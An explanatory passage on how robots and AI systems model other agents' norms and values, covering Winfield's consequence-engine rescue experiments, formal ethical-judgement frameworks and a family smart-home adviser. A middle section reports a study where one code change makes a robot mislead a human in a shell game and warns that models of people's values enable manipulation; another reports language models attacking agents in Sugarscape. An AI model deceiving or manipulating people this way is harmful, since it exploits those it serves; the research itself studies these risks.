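# How AI systems model the ethics of the people and AI systems they deal with

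## What does it mean to model another agent as an ethical actor?

An AI system models another agent as an ethical actor when it represents the values and rules about right and wrong that the agent acts on, and uses that representation to predict, judge or work with the agent. The system that builds the model is the modeller, and the person or AI system it represents is the modelled agent. A chess program models its opponent too, but that model contains only moves and the aim of winning. A model of an ethical actor also includes commitments such as keeping promises, respecting other people's property or refusing to cheat, sometimes to the agent's own disadvantage.

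Calling an agent an "ethical actor" leaves open whether it is morally responsible for what it does. The more common term, "moral agent", invites dispute on that point. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) uses a definition from Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, which counts anything whose actions can cause moral good or evil as a moral agent. The paper concedes that some readers will find this too broad, since it may include simple animals and agents that nobody could hold responsible. A robot that has to predict what a small child or a confused patient will do needs a model of that person, whether or not they are morally responsible for their actions.

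The usual reason for wanting such a model is prediction. According to Robohub's *teaching robots to behave ethically*, a robot that could infer people's mental states and understood their social and moral norms would predict their behavior far better and interact with them more safely. Another reason is cooperation. Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil (2015), in *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents*, argue that a robot collaborator must be able to learn, represent, activate and apply norms. A third reason is that machines act on people's behalf. Lewis and Sarkadi (2023), in *Reflective Artificial Intelligence*, point out that when people hand a task to a machine, much of what a human mind would have contributed is lost. They cite a recruiting tool at Amazon that learned from past hiring decisions and discriminated by gender. The tool had no way to check its results against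 prevailing norms, as a professional recruiter could have done. Finally, judging an act fairly requires knowing why the person did it, which a record of their movements doesn't show.

### A visitor at the medicine cupboard

Suppose a care robot works in an elderly patient's home, and a visitor takes a box of tablets from the patient's medicine cupboard. The robot can predict different things about what will happen next depending on how it models the visitor.

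The simplest model treats the visitor as a moving body. *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind* (Winfield, 2018) describes robots that model others as "ballistic", which means they assume each one will keep its current speed and heading unless an obstacle gets in the way. In a narrow hallway, this may be all the robot needs to predict when the visitor will reach the door and keep clear. But the prediction would be the same if the visitor were carrying a cup of tea, because the model includes only movement and obstacles.

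A model that includes an agent's goals can explain the agent's movements as well as predict them. In one experiment Winfield reports, a robot watched another robot make a detour. The watching robot inferred that the detour was part of the other's goal only if the direct route had been open. By the same reasoning, a visitor who could have walked straight to the patient's armchair but went by the cupboard probably went there for something. The robot can then predict that a visitor who finds the box empty will try the next shelf. *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026) describes this kind of explanation as arguably the main reason to give machines such models, because software that only forecasts trajectories cannot explain why anyone moves as they do.

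Goals still don't explain why someone who wants the tablets might leave them alone. Perhaps the household has a rule that only the nurse takes medicine from the cupboard. A visitor who follows the rule will ask the nurse. One who knows the rule and takes the box anyway may hurry, or start explaining when the patient looks up. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, distinguishes norms like this from physical constraints. A driver can run a red light, perhaps at the risk of a penalty, but can't drive through a concrete barrier. So the robot can't treat the household rule as a physical constraint, and its model has to allow for people breaking the rule and for what they do afterwards.

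Now suppose the patient is in pain, the nurse is two hours away, and the patient asks the visitor for a tablet. The rule is to wait, but kindness is a reason to fetch the box. What the visitor does depends on how much weight they give to the patient's comfort, the danger of a wrong dose and the nurse's trust. In Sifakis's framework, an agent uses its value system to weigh such considerations, and may knowingly break a norm because something else matters more to it, even though the norm still prohibits the action. A model that includes the visitor's values can therefore predict that the visitor will fetch the tablets and later admit it to the nurse. A model with only the rules would probably get the first prediction wrong and would have no basis for the second.

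Richer models need more evidence. A moment's observation is enough to establish an agent's position and speed, but a thief, a dutiful daughter and a pharmacist on a house call could all make the same trip to the cupboard. The richest model is also not always worth having. Winfield remarks that people's own models of strangers on a sidewalk can be very simple.

### Norms, values and moral judgements

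The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) defines norms as a group's rules about what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden for its members in different situations. These rules need not be written down. Once a person adopts a norm, it guides what they do and gives them a standard for judging what others do.

One way to distinguish a norm from other regularities, according to *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), is by whether the relevant community accepts or practises it as a rule. A passing trend may be just as widespread without forbidding anything. If ten visitors in a row hang their coats on the left-hand hook, the robot has found only a habit. In *Game theoretic accounts of norms*, Bicchieri and Sontuoso describe an account on which people prefer to conform to a social norm provided they believe both that others will follow it and that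 others think it ought to be followed. This makes the robot's job harder, because to predict what a visitor will do it needs some idea of what that visitor thinks about the other visitors. Someone who supposes that the whole family helps itself from the cupboard, for example, has less reason to ask first.

A value is something a person holds to be good, such as honesty or fairness, and can weigh against other goods. Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues (2017), in *Models for ethical autonomous agents*, report a view from psychology that human values are few and almost universal, but that their order of importance, which they call a value system, varies widely with context. If this view is right, a list of someone's values predicts little about what they will do, since two visitors may both care about honesty and kindness and do opposite things at the cupboard. Even knowing the order of someone's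 values doesn't settle how a given norm applies to a given case. *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers evaluate moral reasoning in AI, finds substantial progress on whether models reflect human moral priorities, and calls for separate tests of how they reason about norms in context.

Moral judgements are the verdicts people reach when someone breaks a moral norm. In *Moral Judgments*, Malle (2020) sorts them into four classes, which the cupboard example can illustrate. "It's bad that the box is gone" is an evaluation, and would still be true if the cat had knocked the box behind the radiator. "Visitors may not take medicine" is a norm judgement, which people often make before anyone acts. "Taking it was wrong" is a wrongness judgement, which applies to intentional violations. "The visitor deserves blame for this" is a blame judgement.

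A robot can make a norm judgement by comparing an action with a rule, but to judge blame it also needs a model of the person. In Boissier and colleagues' account of blame, the observer detects a violation, ties it to an agent, decides whether the agent acted intentionally and, if so, considers the agent's reasons. Selfish or vengeful reasons increase the blame, and self-defence or a greater good reduces it. Reasons can also remove the wrongness altogether, as in Malle's example of a father who hurts his daughter to get sea urchin spines out of her foot.

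Human judgment is a somewhat inconsistent guide to modeling another agent's ethics. *Mental states* (Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which people judged how wrong an act was mainly by what the agent wanted and believed, but gave heavy weight to the actual damage when they assigned blame or punishment. In one American study, strong partisans who learned that a violation was accidental or had a good reason behind it reduced their blame less if the wrongdoer belonged to the other political side. A robot that learned to judge by copying people would probably learn this bias too.

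### Whose ethics?

The modeller's own ethics, its model of the other agent's ethics, and the other agent's actual ethics are easy to confuse, but they may not match. Suppose the designers of the robot in the patient's home gave it the rule that only the nurse hands out tablets. The robot models the visitor as having a laxer rule, that relatives may help. In fact, the visitor also accepts that only the nurse should hand out tablets, but broke that rule because the patient begged.

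Confusing any two of these produces a specific error. If the software uses the robot's own rule as its model of the visitor, it predicts that the visitor will leave the cupboard alone. If it treats its model of the visitor as fact, it may tell the nurse that the visitor sees nothing wrong in taking tablets, which is false and unfair. If it acts on the rule it attributes to the visitor, the robot starts handing out medicine.

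Boissier and colleagues keep these apart when they list what an ethically competent artificial agent should be able to do. It should represent its own ethics and another agent's, check whether the other agent's behaviour follows that agent's ethics, and judge those ethics by comparing the two. The checking step is for people like this visitor, who act against a rule they hold. Asking the visitor might not help, because the norms people avow can differ from the ones they have internalised. Most work in machine ethics has dealt only with the modeller's own ethics. Nallur (2020) surveys the field in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* and finds that computer scientists have mainly built techniques for regulating an agent's own behaviour towards others.

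An agent can represent a rule without endorsing it, as an anthropologist does when stating the marriage rules of a village precisely but living by none of them. Similarly, language models can recognise which action serves a value even if they don't rank that value highly themselves. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) turned 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit into 15,000 multiple-choice questions, each with four possible actions that served four different values. When told to pick the action that matched a named value, four models were right 88.7% of the time on average, compared with 25% for guessing. For achievement, they were right about 83.5% of the time, although they gave it low priority on a standard values questionnaire. This separation is useful for prediction, but it also means that a system may contain the right rules and still not behave well. *Full-Stack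 Alignment* likewise argues that having the content of human norms inside a system does not make the system aligned with them.

### Theory of mind and its two accounts

Psychologists and philosophers use the term theory of mind for the ability to predict and explain what others do from what they believe, want and intend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) gives the example of Steve, who wants a banana and believes there are none left at home but some at the grocery store. Anyone who knows this can explain why he has just gone out, predict where he is heading, and meet him there or prepare a surprise party while he is out.

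How people do this has long been disputed. According to one account, theory-theory, they rely on a body of knowledge about how minds work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) describes this knowledge as a theory of behaviour represented in the brain. A robot built this way might store the generalisation that relatives in this house fetch tablets when the patient asks, identify the visitor as a relative, and infer that the visitor will fetch the tablets if the patient asks.

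In simulation theory, people predict what others will do by using their own decision-making rather than a stored theory of how minds work. To guess a chess opponent's next move, a player imagines having the opponent's beliefs and goals, decides what to do, and expects the opponent to do the same. Simulating an ethical actor also requires imagining the other's norms and values. If the robot imagines having the visitor's position and knowledge but keeps its own rule about the nurse, it works out what it would do at the cupboard itself and mistakes its own ethics for the visitor's.

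Cuzzolin objects that storing a very large number of theories about other people would be wasteful. Simulation is also limited, because it works best between agents of the same kind. As Winfield says, you understand your partner's intentions much better than your cat's. Cuzzolin proposes that a machine with no evidence about someone should start by simulating them with its own thinking process, then keep updating the model as it gains experience. The machine's first guess about a stranger's ethics will therefore be its own ethics, so its early predictions deserve the least trust where the stranger's ethics are likely to differ from its own.

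Engineers call any computer model that runs forward in time a "simulation", but the philosopher Susan Hurley argued that simulating a mind means reusing one's own mental machinery. On her view, a process that generates its output from stored information belongs with theory-theory, even if it looks like a simulation. By that test, a robot is using a theory when it predicts the visitor's movements by running a physics program that treats the visitor as a ballistic body. Winfield calls this approach a hybrid, in which the robot simulates itself and applies a simple theory to everyone else.

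### Where a model runs

A model of an agent gives predictions only when something puts it in a situation. Researchers use three sorts of simulated context for this.

An internal simulator is a program inside a robot that models the robot, its surroundings and the people nearby, and tests the robot's possible next actions before the robot takes one. It suits decisions over the next few seconds, such as whether to cross a visitor's path. It handles distance and timing well, but doesn't represent ownership or permission unless a designer adds them.

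Game worlds have fixed rules, limited moves and countable outcomes, so researchers can use them to compare how agents share, trust or compete over many trials. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an experiment by Masumori and Ikegami in Sugarscape, a simulated landscape where agents live off a scarce resource. Claude models put sharing ahead of attacking. Under the default prompt, GPT-4o attacked other agents in 83% of trials and the Gemini 2.5 models in 50%. These results cover only the choices that the game offers, and an agent in a game without speech cannot, for example, apologise or ask permission.

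The third context is a scene described in words to a language model, which then answers or acts as someone in it. This context suits questions about what a particular person, such as a retired nurse who distrusts painkillers, would think it right to do. A scene can also include several people. *Doing Things with Words* (2025) uses Concordia, a framework that calls the language model separately for each simulated person, while a "game master" determines how their actions affect one another. A description can include promises, family history and professional duties, but the model's answer may change with the wording. Huang and colleagues measured this effect by wording their instructions in five different ways. The models' scores on the values questionnaire varied by 9.3% on average, while their choices in described situations varied by only 2.5%. This is some reason to give a model a situation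 to decide rather than a list of values to rate.

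## What can a robot achieve by simulating the people around it?

Until 2014 the roboticist Alan Winfield thought it was impossible to build a robot that chose its actions by ethical rules. Thinking about very simple cases changed his mind, as he recalls in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't* (Winfield, 2025). If you see someone about to walk into a hole in the pavement, you will probably step in. You can do so because you can predict where the walker is going and what difference stepping in would make. To give a robot this ability, Winfield's group at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory put a simulator inside it and ran the simulator while the robot moved. Engineers routinely use simulators to test robot software before running it on the real machine.

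A consequence engine simulates each action a robot could perform next, such as moving to a particular point. At the start of each cycle, a tracker supplies the positions and headings of the robot and everyone near it, and the engine sets up its simulator to match. The simulator contains models of the surroundings, the robot and the other parties, along with a copy of the robot's own control program. For each possible action, the engine runs the scene forward about ten seconds, and an evaluator scores the danger of the outcome for the robot and for each of the others. The engine then applies a safety or ethical rule to the scores and passes its advice to the robot's controller, which selects the action.

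The whole cycle takes half a second. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, used a simulator that ran about 600 times faster than real time, so each cycle allowed 300 simulated seconds, enough to test about thirty actions for ten seconds each. The engine runs alongside the controller, and the robot can still drive if someone switches the engine off. According to Robohub, the engine's purpose is to rule out actions, although in the rescue experiments below it also proposes actions that the robot would not otherwise have taken.

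A robot could store a list of which actions lead to which outcomes instead of using a simulator. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *An architecture for ethical robots*, expect this to take less computing, but a simulation can also give the right answer in situations the robot has never encountered.

### The hole in the floor

Winfield, Blum and Liu explain the ethical rule with an example. A robot and a person are heading for a hole, and the robot has four possible actions. The evaluator scores each outcome from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).

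| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | The robot is safe and the person falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | The robot bumps into the person at low speed |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The robot is safe and the person falls in |

A robot programmed to protect only itself would turn left or stand still. Under the ethical rule, the robot first checks the person's column. If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot picks an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it picks the action with the lowest danger to the person. Here the person's scores are 10, 10, 4 and 10, so the robot goes ahead right and causes the collision.

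In his 2025 talk, Winfield instead described the robot as choosing the action with the lowest combined score. The totals are 10, 20, 8 and 10, so the robot still goes ahead right. But the two rules can lead to different actions. If a collision scored 6 for each party, its total would be 12, and a robot using the combined score would let the person fall, because that total is only 10. A robot following the original rule would still block the way, because 6 is less than 10. The choice of rule therefore determines how much harm to itself the robot will accept to protect someone else.

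### Corridors and pavements

In *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots*, Blum, Winfield and Hafner (2018) first tested whether the engine made the robot itself safer. A small wheeled robot had to cross a corridor 2.2 metres long and one metre wide while five others, standing in for people, wandered around and turned only to avoid obstacles. The researchers counted any moment when another robot was within 22 centimetres as unsafe. They ran the crossing 54 times with the engine and 54 times without it, from matching starting positions.

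Without the engine, the robot drove straight for the far end and spent 25.2% of its time too close to another robot. The engine cut that to 2.0% but increased the average crossing time from 19.6 to 31.6 seconds. Winfield's later review gives the remaining risk as zero, slightly below the measured figure.

The conditions were favourable because an overhead motion-capture system gave the robot everyone's exact position, and its simulator ran the same control code as the five wanderers. A robot in a hospital would have no such code for the people around it. Blum and colleagues reply that simple models predict human walkers quite well in some situations, such as on a sidewalk or in a panicking crowd. They also found that the robot shouldn't look too far ahead, because a longer simulated future is more likely to contain a dangerous encounter. A robot that looked ahead indefinitely would find every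 action unsafe and never move.

The wanderers in the corridor weren't trying to predict anything, but Winfield reports a second experiment in which two robots, each with its own engine, approached each other head-on. Each assumed that the other would carry straight on, when in fact the other was also anticipating. In four of five runs they passed without trouble, usually because one turned early. The mistake mattered in the remaining run, when both turned at the same moment into each other's path and did the sidestepping "dance" that people do on pavements before they got by.

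### Rescues and a dilemma

In their first rescue trials, Winfield, Blum and Liu marked out a virtual hole, 60 centimetres square, that only the ethical robot could detect. A second robot played the human and drove straight towards the hole. In every run, the ethical robot left its route and cut across the second robot's path. This triggered the second robot's obstacle avoidance, which made it veer away from the hole. The ethical robot then continued to its own destination.

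Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, moved the idea to humanoid robots and gave them a version of Isaac Asimov's three laws: protect people, obey them, and protect yourself, in that order. For each possible action, the robot predicts the distance *d*, in metres, between the person's final position and the dangerous spot, and converts it into a safety value:

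safety = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*d* − 0.25)))

The value is about 0.08 at the spot itself and 0.92 half a metre away. If it is 0.75 or less, meaning a distance of about 36 centimetres or less, the action's score depends only on the person's safety. Above 0.75, the score depends instead on the robot's own safety and any order from the person.

In the hardest of the four experiments, the "human" ordered the robot to go to one place and then walked towards danger at another. The robot disobeyed, blocked the walker's path, and carried out the order once the walker had stopped. It had time to do this because it could walk at 8 centimetres per second and the "human" only at 3.

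Winfield, Blum and Liu made the rescue harder by sending two proxy humans towards the hole at once. Winfield's blog post *Towards an Ethical Robot* (2014) explains that the team deliberately gave the robot no rule for choosing between them, partly because they thought ethicists, not engineers, should write such a rule. In 33 runs the robot saved one proxy 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times, even though there was time to save one. In the failures it started towards one, detected the danger to the other, turned, and lost the time it needed. In three of five trials with humanoids, the robot also set off towards one person and then switched to the other.

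This happens because the engine starts afresh in every cycle, with no record of what the robot was already doing. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2015), in *Ethics for Autonomous Robots*, think that fixing this by making the robot stick to its first choice would be just as bad.

In Vanderelst and Winfield's 2016 version of the humanoid study, two "humans" walked towards two dangerous places at different speeds. The researchers thought it reasonable to save whoever was closest to danger first, but the robot surprised them by going to the slower walker, who was farther away. Nobody had intended it to favour slow walkers. The robot added up the two people's predicted safety for each single action, and the total was higher when it went to the slower walker.

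They address such surprises with formal verification, in which software checks every decision a program could make against a stated requirement. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues built a later version designed for verification, described in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*. It expresses the ethical rules as explicit logic and logs the robot's reasoning for people to inspect. The researchers acknowledge that in an unpredictable world verification cannot show that a robot always does the right thing, only that it acts for the right reasons given what it believes. A robot with a false belief about a person could therefore pass the check and still treat that person badly.

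### What the robot knows about the person

In some experiments the robot could speak before intervening. By default it modelled every walker as "irresponsible", meaning unaware of the danger. It called out "danger!", and if the walker answered "ok, understood", it changed its model of that walker to "responsible" and let them carry on towards the danger zone. Winfield describes this exchange in his review but gives no trial numbers for it.

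This is the closest these robots come to modelling people's conduct as well as their movement. It is useful because people would soon find a robot unbearable if it physically blocked them when they knew what they were doing. But the new label records only that the person has answered a warning. Suppose the care robot tells the visitor at the medicine cupboard that only the nurse may take tablets, and the visitor says "I know". The robot has learned that the visitor knows the rule, but it still can't tell whether the visitor accepts the rule or what might outweigh it.

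Vanderelst and Winfield list everything their robot assumes about the human: that she walks in a straight line to her goal, is less safe the nearer she gets to the dangerous place, will stop within half a metre of the robot, and prefers the robot to follow her orders. The robot guesses her goal from the direction of her gaze. Only the last assumption concerns what she wants, and none concerns what she thinks is right. All the ethics is in the robot's scoring rule, which people wrote. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015), which verifies a model of the engine, says that its language presumes someone outside the system has already decided the ethical priorities.

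This is enough for holes in the floor. Almost nobody wants to fall into one, so the robot can protect a stranger without knowing anything about the stranger's values. It works less well where people disagree about what counts as harm. Vanderelst and Winfield consider a robot that reminds a patient to take her medicine, an example from Michael and Susan Anderson. The robot accepts a refusal if the benefit of the drug and the harm of missing it are both below a set threshold, and a health worker or a database supplies the figures. They conclude that their architecture could handle this case, and it probably could. But a patient who refuses because the tablets leave her too drowsy to talk to her daughter would get the same response as one who refuses out of irritation.

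Nothing in the engine's design prevents the simulated person from having norms too. Vanderelst and Winfield expect the model of the human to be the hardest part to build, but they argue that it only has to be as complex as the robot and its job require. They point to a shopping assistant that predicts when to approach a customer, and to a robot that Nigam and Riek trained to recognise when approaching people is acceptable in different social settings. The second robot uses a social norm, but only to govern what the robot itself may do, not to predict what the simulated person will do. In June 2025 Winfield still presented the 2014 trials as his working example, and said that no ethical robots were in real-world use yet and that there probably wouldn't be any for some years.

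### Running the engine from the other's position

A robot can run the whole engine from another agent's position, as if it were that agent, instead of treating the agent as a moving body. One robot did this to work out whether another robot's detour was deliberate. It simulated the routes it would have taken to each goal the other robot might have had, and compared them with the route it saw.

It helped that the two robots were built alike. Winfield thinks the method can also work with people at the basic level of physical actions and their results, since people and robots both sense the world and move about in it.

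The method could go wrong if the robot assumes that others know what it knows. In the rescue trials, the ethical robot could detect the hole but the proxy human couldn't. When the ethical robot was alone, it steered round the hole every time. If it had run its own engine from the proxy human's position without removing its own knowledge of the hole, it would have predicted that the proxy human would steer round it too, and would have had no reason to intervene. In this case, the cruder model, which treats the proxy human as a body moving in a straight line, gives the better prediction.

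### The same machinery turned against people

A robot that can predict what will hurt someone can use that prediction to hurt them. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, demonstrated this with a version of the shell game, in which a player guesses which cup hides the ball. Two places on the floor served as cups, and one humanoid robot, playing the human, had to choose between them. The other humanoid knew the right answer and could do nothing, walk to either place, or point to either place. It predicted where each action would leave both of them, and gave each a value *q* that rose with distance from the wrong place.

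The researchers then changed the single line of code that turned these values into a score:

| Version | Score for an action | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | *q* of the human | Pointed to the right place when the human was heading for the wrong one |
| Competitive | *q* of the robot | Went to the right place itself, whatever the human did |
| Aggressive | minus *q* of the human | Pointed to the wrong place when the human was heading for the right one |

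The aggressive robot gained nothing from its behaviour. When the human was already making a mistake, it did nothing.

The demonstration is simple, and the aggressive version works partly because the "human" goes wherever the robot points. A real player who lost money this way would soon ignore the robot. But a swindler's robot with a better model of people could predict when its victim was growing suspicious, and adjust. Vanderelst and Winfield argue more generally that ethical robots will need to understand people's preferences, emotions and weaknesses, and that the better they understand them, the more an unscrupulous manufacturer can exploit that understanding. The same is true of a model of someone's values. A robot that knows the visitor can't bear to see the patient in pain can use that to comfort the visitor or to manipulate them.

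They considered a safeguard that would shut a robot down unless it confirmed its ethical rules with a secure server, but doubted that this would stop a determined designer or hacker. They concluded that engineering alone can't prevent misuse, that governance backed by legislation is necessary, and that people must remain responsible for how robots behave.

In their other 2016 paper, Vanderelst and Winfield listed the option of different settings for different users as an advantage of a separate ethical layer. But Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* describes adjustable settings as perhaps a more serious risk than dishonest manufacturers, because a user or a support engineer could choose the wrong ones by mistake.

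## How can another agent's ethics be written down and used to judge it?

The ethical robots in the Bristol experiments couldn't judge anyone by a different standard from their own, because their only ethics was in the formula that scored their actions and their software had nowhere to store another. *Ethical Judgment of Agents' Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier, 2016) presents a design for software agents that can do this. The design splits an agent's ethics into separate lists of values, rules and principles, which a program can read and exchange for someone else's. An agent uses the same procedure to choose its own actions and to judge other agents' actions, and the result depends on whose lists it loads.

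### The steps of a judgement

The agent uses its desires and its beliefs about the situation to work out which actions it wants to perform and which it can perform. It then uses two lists to decide which actions are moral.

The first list contains value supports. A value support links a value to an action that serves it in a particular situation. For example, giving supports generosity if the receiver is poor:

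⟨⟨give(α), {belief(poor(α))}⟩, generosity⟩

Here α stands for any agent. A value can have several supports. Honesty, for instance, can mean never saying what you don't believe, and it can also mean correcting people whose beliefs differ from yours.

The second list contains moral rules. Each rule is a tuple ⟨*w*, *o*, *m*⟩, where *w* is a situation, *o* is the action or value that the rule is about, and *m* is a verdict such as "moral" or "immoral". The rule that being honest with a liar is quite good looks like this:

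⟨{liar(α)}, ⟨_, honesty⟩, quite good⟩

The blank is where the rule could have named an action. Since it names none, the rule covers every action that supports honesty.

Value supports and moral rules together make up a theory of the good, which doesn't yet settle what an agent should do. For example, a starving orphan's theft of an apple from a supermarket is bad under the rules, yet some philosophers find it acceptable. Cointe and colleagues therefore add a theory of the right, which consists of ethical principles and an order of preference among them. Each principle is a test that an action passes or fails, given the agent's abilities, desires and moral rules. The agent looks for actions that pass its most preferred principle, and uses the next ones to break ties.

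The paper illustrates this with a case that Benjamin Constant raised against Immanuel Kant. A man hides in a friend's house, and a killer comes to the door and asks the friend where he is. The friend can tell the truth, lie or refuse to answer. One principle accepts any possible action that a moral rule or a desire supports, so all three actions pass. Another rejects any action that a moral rule forbids. The friend's rules are to prevent murders and not to lie, so only refusing passes. The third, the doctrine of double effect, permits an act with a bad side effect if the act is acceptable in itself, the harm is neither the aim nor the means, and the reason is serious enough. In the paper's table, lying fails this test and telling the truth passes it.

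Refusing passes all three tests, so it ranks first whatever order the friend puts the tests in. But many people would reject a version of double effect that lets the friend give the man up. Somebody has to write each principle as a function, and Cointe and colleagues acknowledge that their principles need more precise definitions.

### Robin Hood judges Little John

Their demonstration program has characters from the Robin Hood legend, who can give, steal, tax, court someone or wait. Robin Hood believes that Paul is the only poor person. He wants to court Marian and steal from the rich, and one of his rules is that generosity to the poor is moral. The table shows how some of his options rate on the three principles he most prefers.

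| Robin's option | 1. Moral and desired | 2. Moral and not unwanted | 3. Desired and not immoral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give to Paul | No | Yes | No |
| Give to Peter | No | No | No |
| Steal from Prince John | No | No | Yes |
| Court Marian | No | No | Yes |

No action passes the first test and only giving to Paul passes the second, so Robin gives to Paul. If he preferred the third principle to the second, he would go robbing or courting instead.

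Now Little John gives to Peter, and Robin judges him. In a blind judgement, Robin knows only what Little John did and relies on his own beliefs, desires, rules and principles for everything else. According to these, the right action was to give to Paul, so the program labels Little John unethical.

In a partially informed judgement, Robin replaces some of his own data with Little John's. Little John believes that Peter is poor and Paul is rich. Given those beliefs, Robin's own rules and principles recommend giving to Peter, so the program labels Little John ethical. In a fully informed judgement, Robin replaces all his data, including his rules and principles, with Little John's and reruns Little John's whole decision.

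The verdict changed although Robin's ethics stayed the same. He and Little John disagreed about how much money Peter had, and in the blind judgement this looked like a disagreement about ethics. The care robot could make the same mistake at the medicine cupboard. Suppose the visitor believes the nurse has just phoned to ask for the box. The visitor then thinks fetching it follows the household rule, but a robot that doesn't know about the call will report a violation.

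In *Ethics and autonomous agents*, a later report on the same line of work, Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues (2018) acknowledge that a verdict of "unethical" doesn't show whether the two agents differ over the facts, the good or the right. A judge with enough information could find out by replacing its own data with the other agent's, one kind at a time. Using the other agent's beliefs tests for a dispute about facts. Using its moral rules lets the judge hold it to duties the judge doesn't share, as people do when they judge a physician by the medical code. Using its principles shows how it weighs duty against desire, and helps the judge estimate how the other agent would judge it in return. This won't always identify a single source of disagreement. For example, Robin would also have approved of the gift if he had kept his own beliefs but adopted a rule that giving to anyone is moral.

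A fully informed judgement tests whether agents follow their own ethics, but those ethics may be very bad. Suppose Prince John believes that taxing the poor is moral, and he taxes Paul, who is poor. If Robin's program has all the prince's data, it finds nothing wrong with the tax. To object, Robin has to go back to his own rules or compare the two sets of rules directly.

An agent's ethical rules can be hard to learn by watching it. Boissier and colleagues give Little John a rule against stealing from the poor and Friar Tuck a rule against stealing from anyone. Friar Tuck never breaks Little John's rule, so Little John could watch him for years without learning that Tuck's rule is stricter. Tuck can infer that their ethics differ once he sees Little John rob a rich man.

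A model of someone's ethics also helps predict what they will do. After robbing a rich man, Little John has enough money to count as rich himself. Boissier and colleagues argue that Robin shouldn't immediately start treating him as rich, because Little John's ethics will lead him to give the money away.

### From verdicts to trust

One reason to judge other agents is to decide which to work with. Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier explored this on a simulated stock market, starting with agents that judged only their own trades. In *Multi-Agent Based Ethical Asset Management*, they gave two ethical traders beliefs about companies and a set of environmental values. Trading shares in Legrand, an electrical equipment maker, was moral because the company had an environmental label. Trading shares in the energy company EDF was both moral and immoral, because its nuclear power helps against climate change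 but doesn't promote renewable energy.

None of the traders' principles allowed an immoral action, so the trader whose portfolio was examined never traded EDF. It couldn't sell the EDF shares it already had, so it held the same number throughout. When no moral trade was available, it traded other shares for profit. Unlike Robin Hood, these traders preferred a desired action that was not immoral to a moral action that was merely not unwanted.

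In the later version, which *Ethics-based Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* also describes, each ethical trader judges other agents' trades as well, and forms an "image" of their ethics. The image starts as a score between 0 and 1:

score = total weight of the actions that the judge approves / total weight of all the actions it has judged

Suppose a trader has made four trades and the judge approves of all but the first. With equal weights, the score is 3/4, or 0.75. In the 2018 report's example, a score of 0.75 or more counts as ethical, so this trader qualifies. If the weights rise from 1 for the oldest trade to 4 for the newest, the first trade counts for less and the score is 9/10. With the same weights, if the judge disapproved of only the newest trade, the score would be 6/10 and the trader would not qualify.

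An agent can also form a separate image of another agent for each set of rules, and so trust a trader's honesty but not its concern for the environment. It can then use this trust in its own moral rules, such as the report's example that it is immoral to be dishonest with an agent you trust to be honest. Judging is an action, so an agent can also have values about how to judge. Boissier and colleagues suggest that forgiveness could mean giving recent actions more weight, and tolerance could mean using a low standard until there is enough evidence.

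The score has some weaknesses. A trader with one approved trade gets a perfect 1, the same as a trader with a thousand. Any mistakes in the judgements behind the score also carry over into it. If Robin keeps judging Little John blindly, every gift to Peter lowers Little John's score, even though Robin and Little John agree about generosity. An agent that chose partners this way would tend to favour those who share its factual beliefs, and could easily mistake this for a preference for good character.

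### When several people's norms conflict

Robin judges one person at a time, but a machine in a family home may have to reconcile different people's ethics. In *Building Jiminy Cricket*, Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2018) designed an adviser for such machines, named after Pinocchio's companion. It stores a separate set of norms for each stakeholder, meaning each party with an interest in what the machine does. In their example, the stakeholders of a smart home are the family, the manufacturer and the legal system. The home detects marijuana in a teenager's room and can do nothing, alert the parents, or alert both the parents and the police.

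The adviser turns their norms, together with what its sensors detect, into arguments:

- **A (parents):** Bad behaviour is a matter for the parents, and once they know, the house shouldn't call the police.
- **B (law):** A minor who smokes marijuana is breaking the law, so the house should call the police.
- **C (manufacturer):** The house should protect its customers' privacy, so it shouldn't call the police.
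- **D (teenager):** If the marijuana is medical, the house can't infer from the smoking that anyone is breaking the law.
- **E (observation):** The marijuana is recreational.

The program records which arguments attack which. B conflicts with A and C. D attacks B's step from smoking marijuana to breaking the law, not the claim that the smoking is illegal. E attacks D. The program then looks for sets of arguments in which no member attacks another, and any outside argument that attacks a member is attacked by a member in return. The largest such sets here are {B, E}, which means calling the police, and {A, C, E}, which means not calling them.

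To choose between them, the adviser compares the values behind each set. In the example, legality ranks highest, followed by responsibility, privacy, autonomy, doing good to consumers and health. Under the democratic principle, one set of values is at least as good as another if, for every value in the second set, the first has one that ranks at least as high. Legality outranks every value in the other set, so the house calls the police. Under the elitist principle, the two sets tie because both include health, the lowest value. The decision to report a teenager to the police therefore depends on the ranking, which Liao and colleagues take as given, and on the choice of principle for comparing the sets.

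The ranking would be unnecessary if the house had no evidence that the marijuana was recreational. The teenager's argument would then defeat the law's, and all the remaining arguments would be against calling the police.

Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023), in *The Jiminy Advisor*, dropped the fixed ranking because stakeholders may not agree on one. The new version looks for a recommendation in up to four steps, and stops as soon as no conflict between obligations remains:

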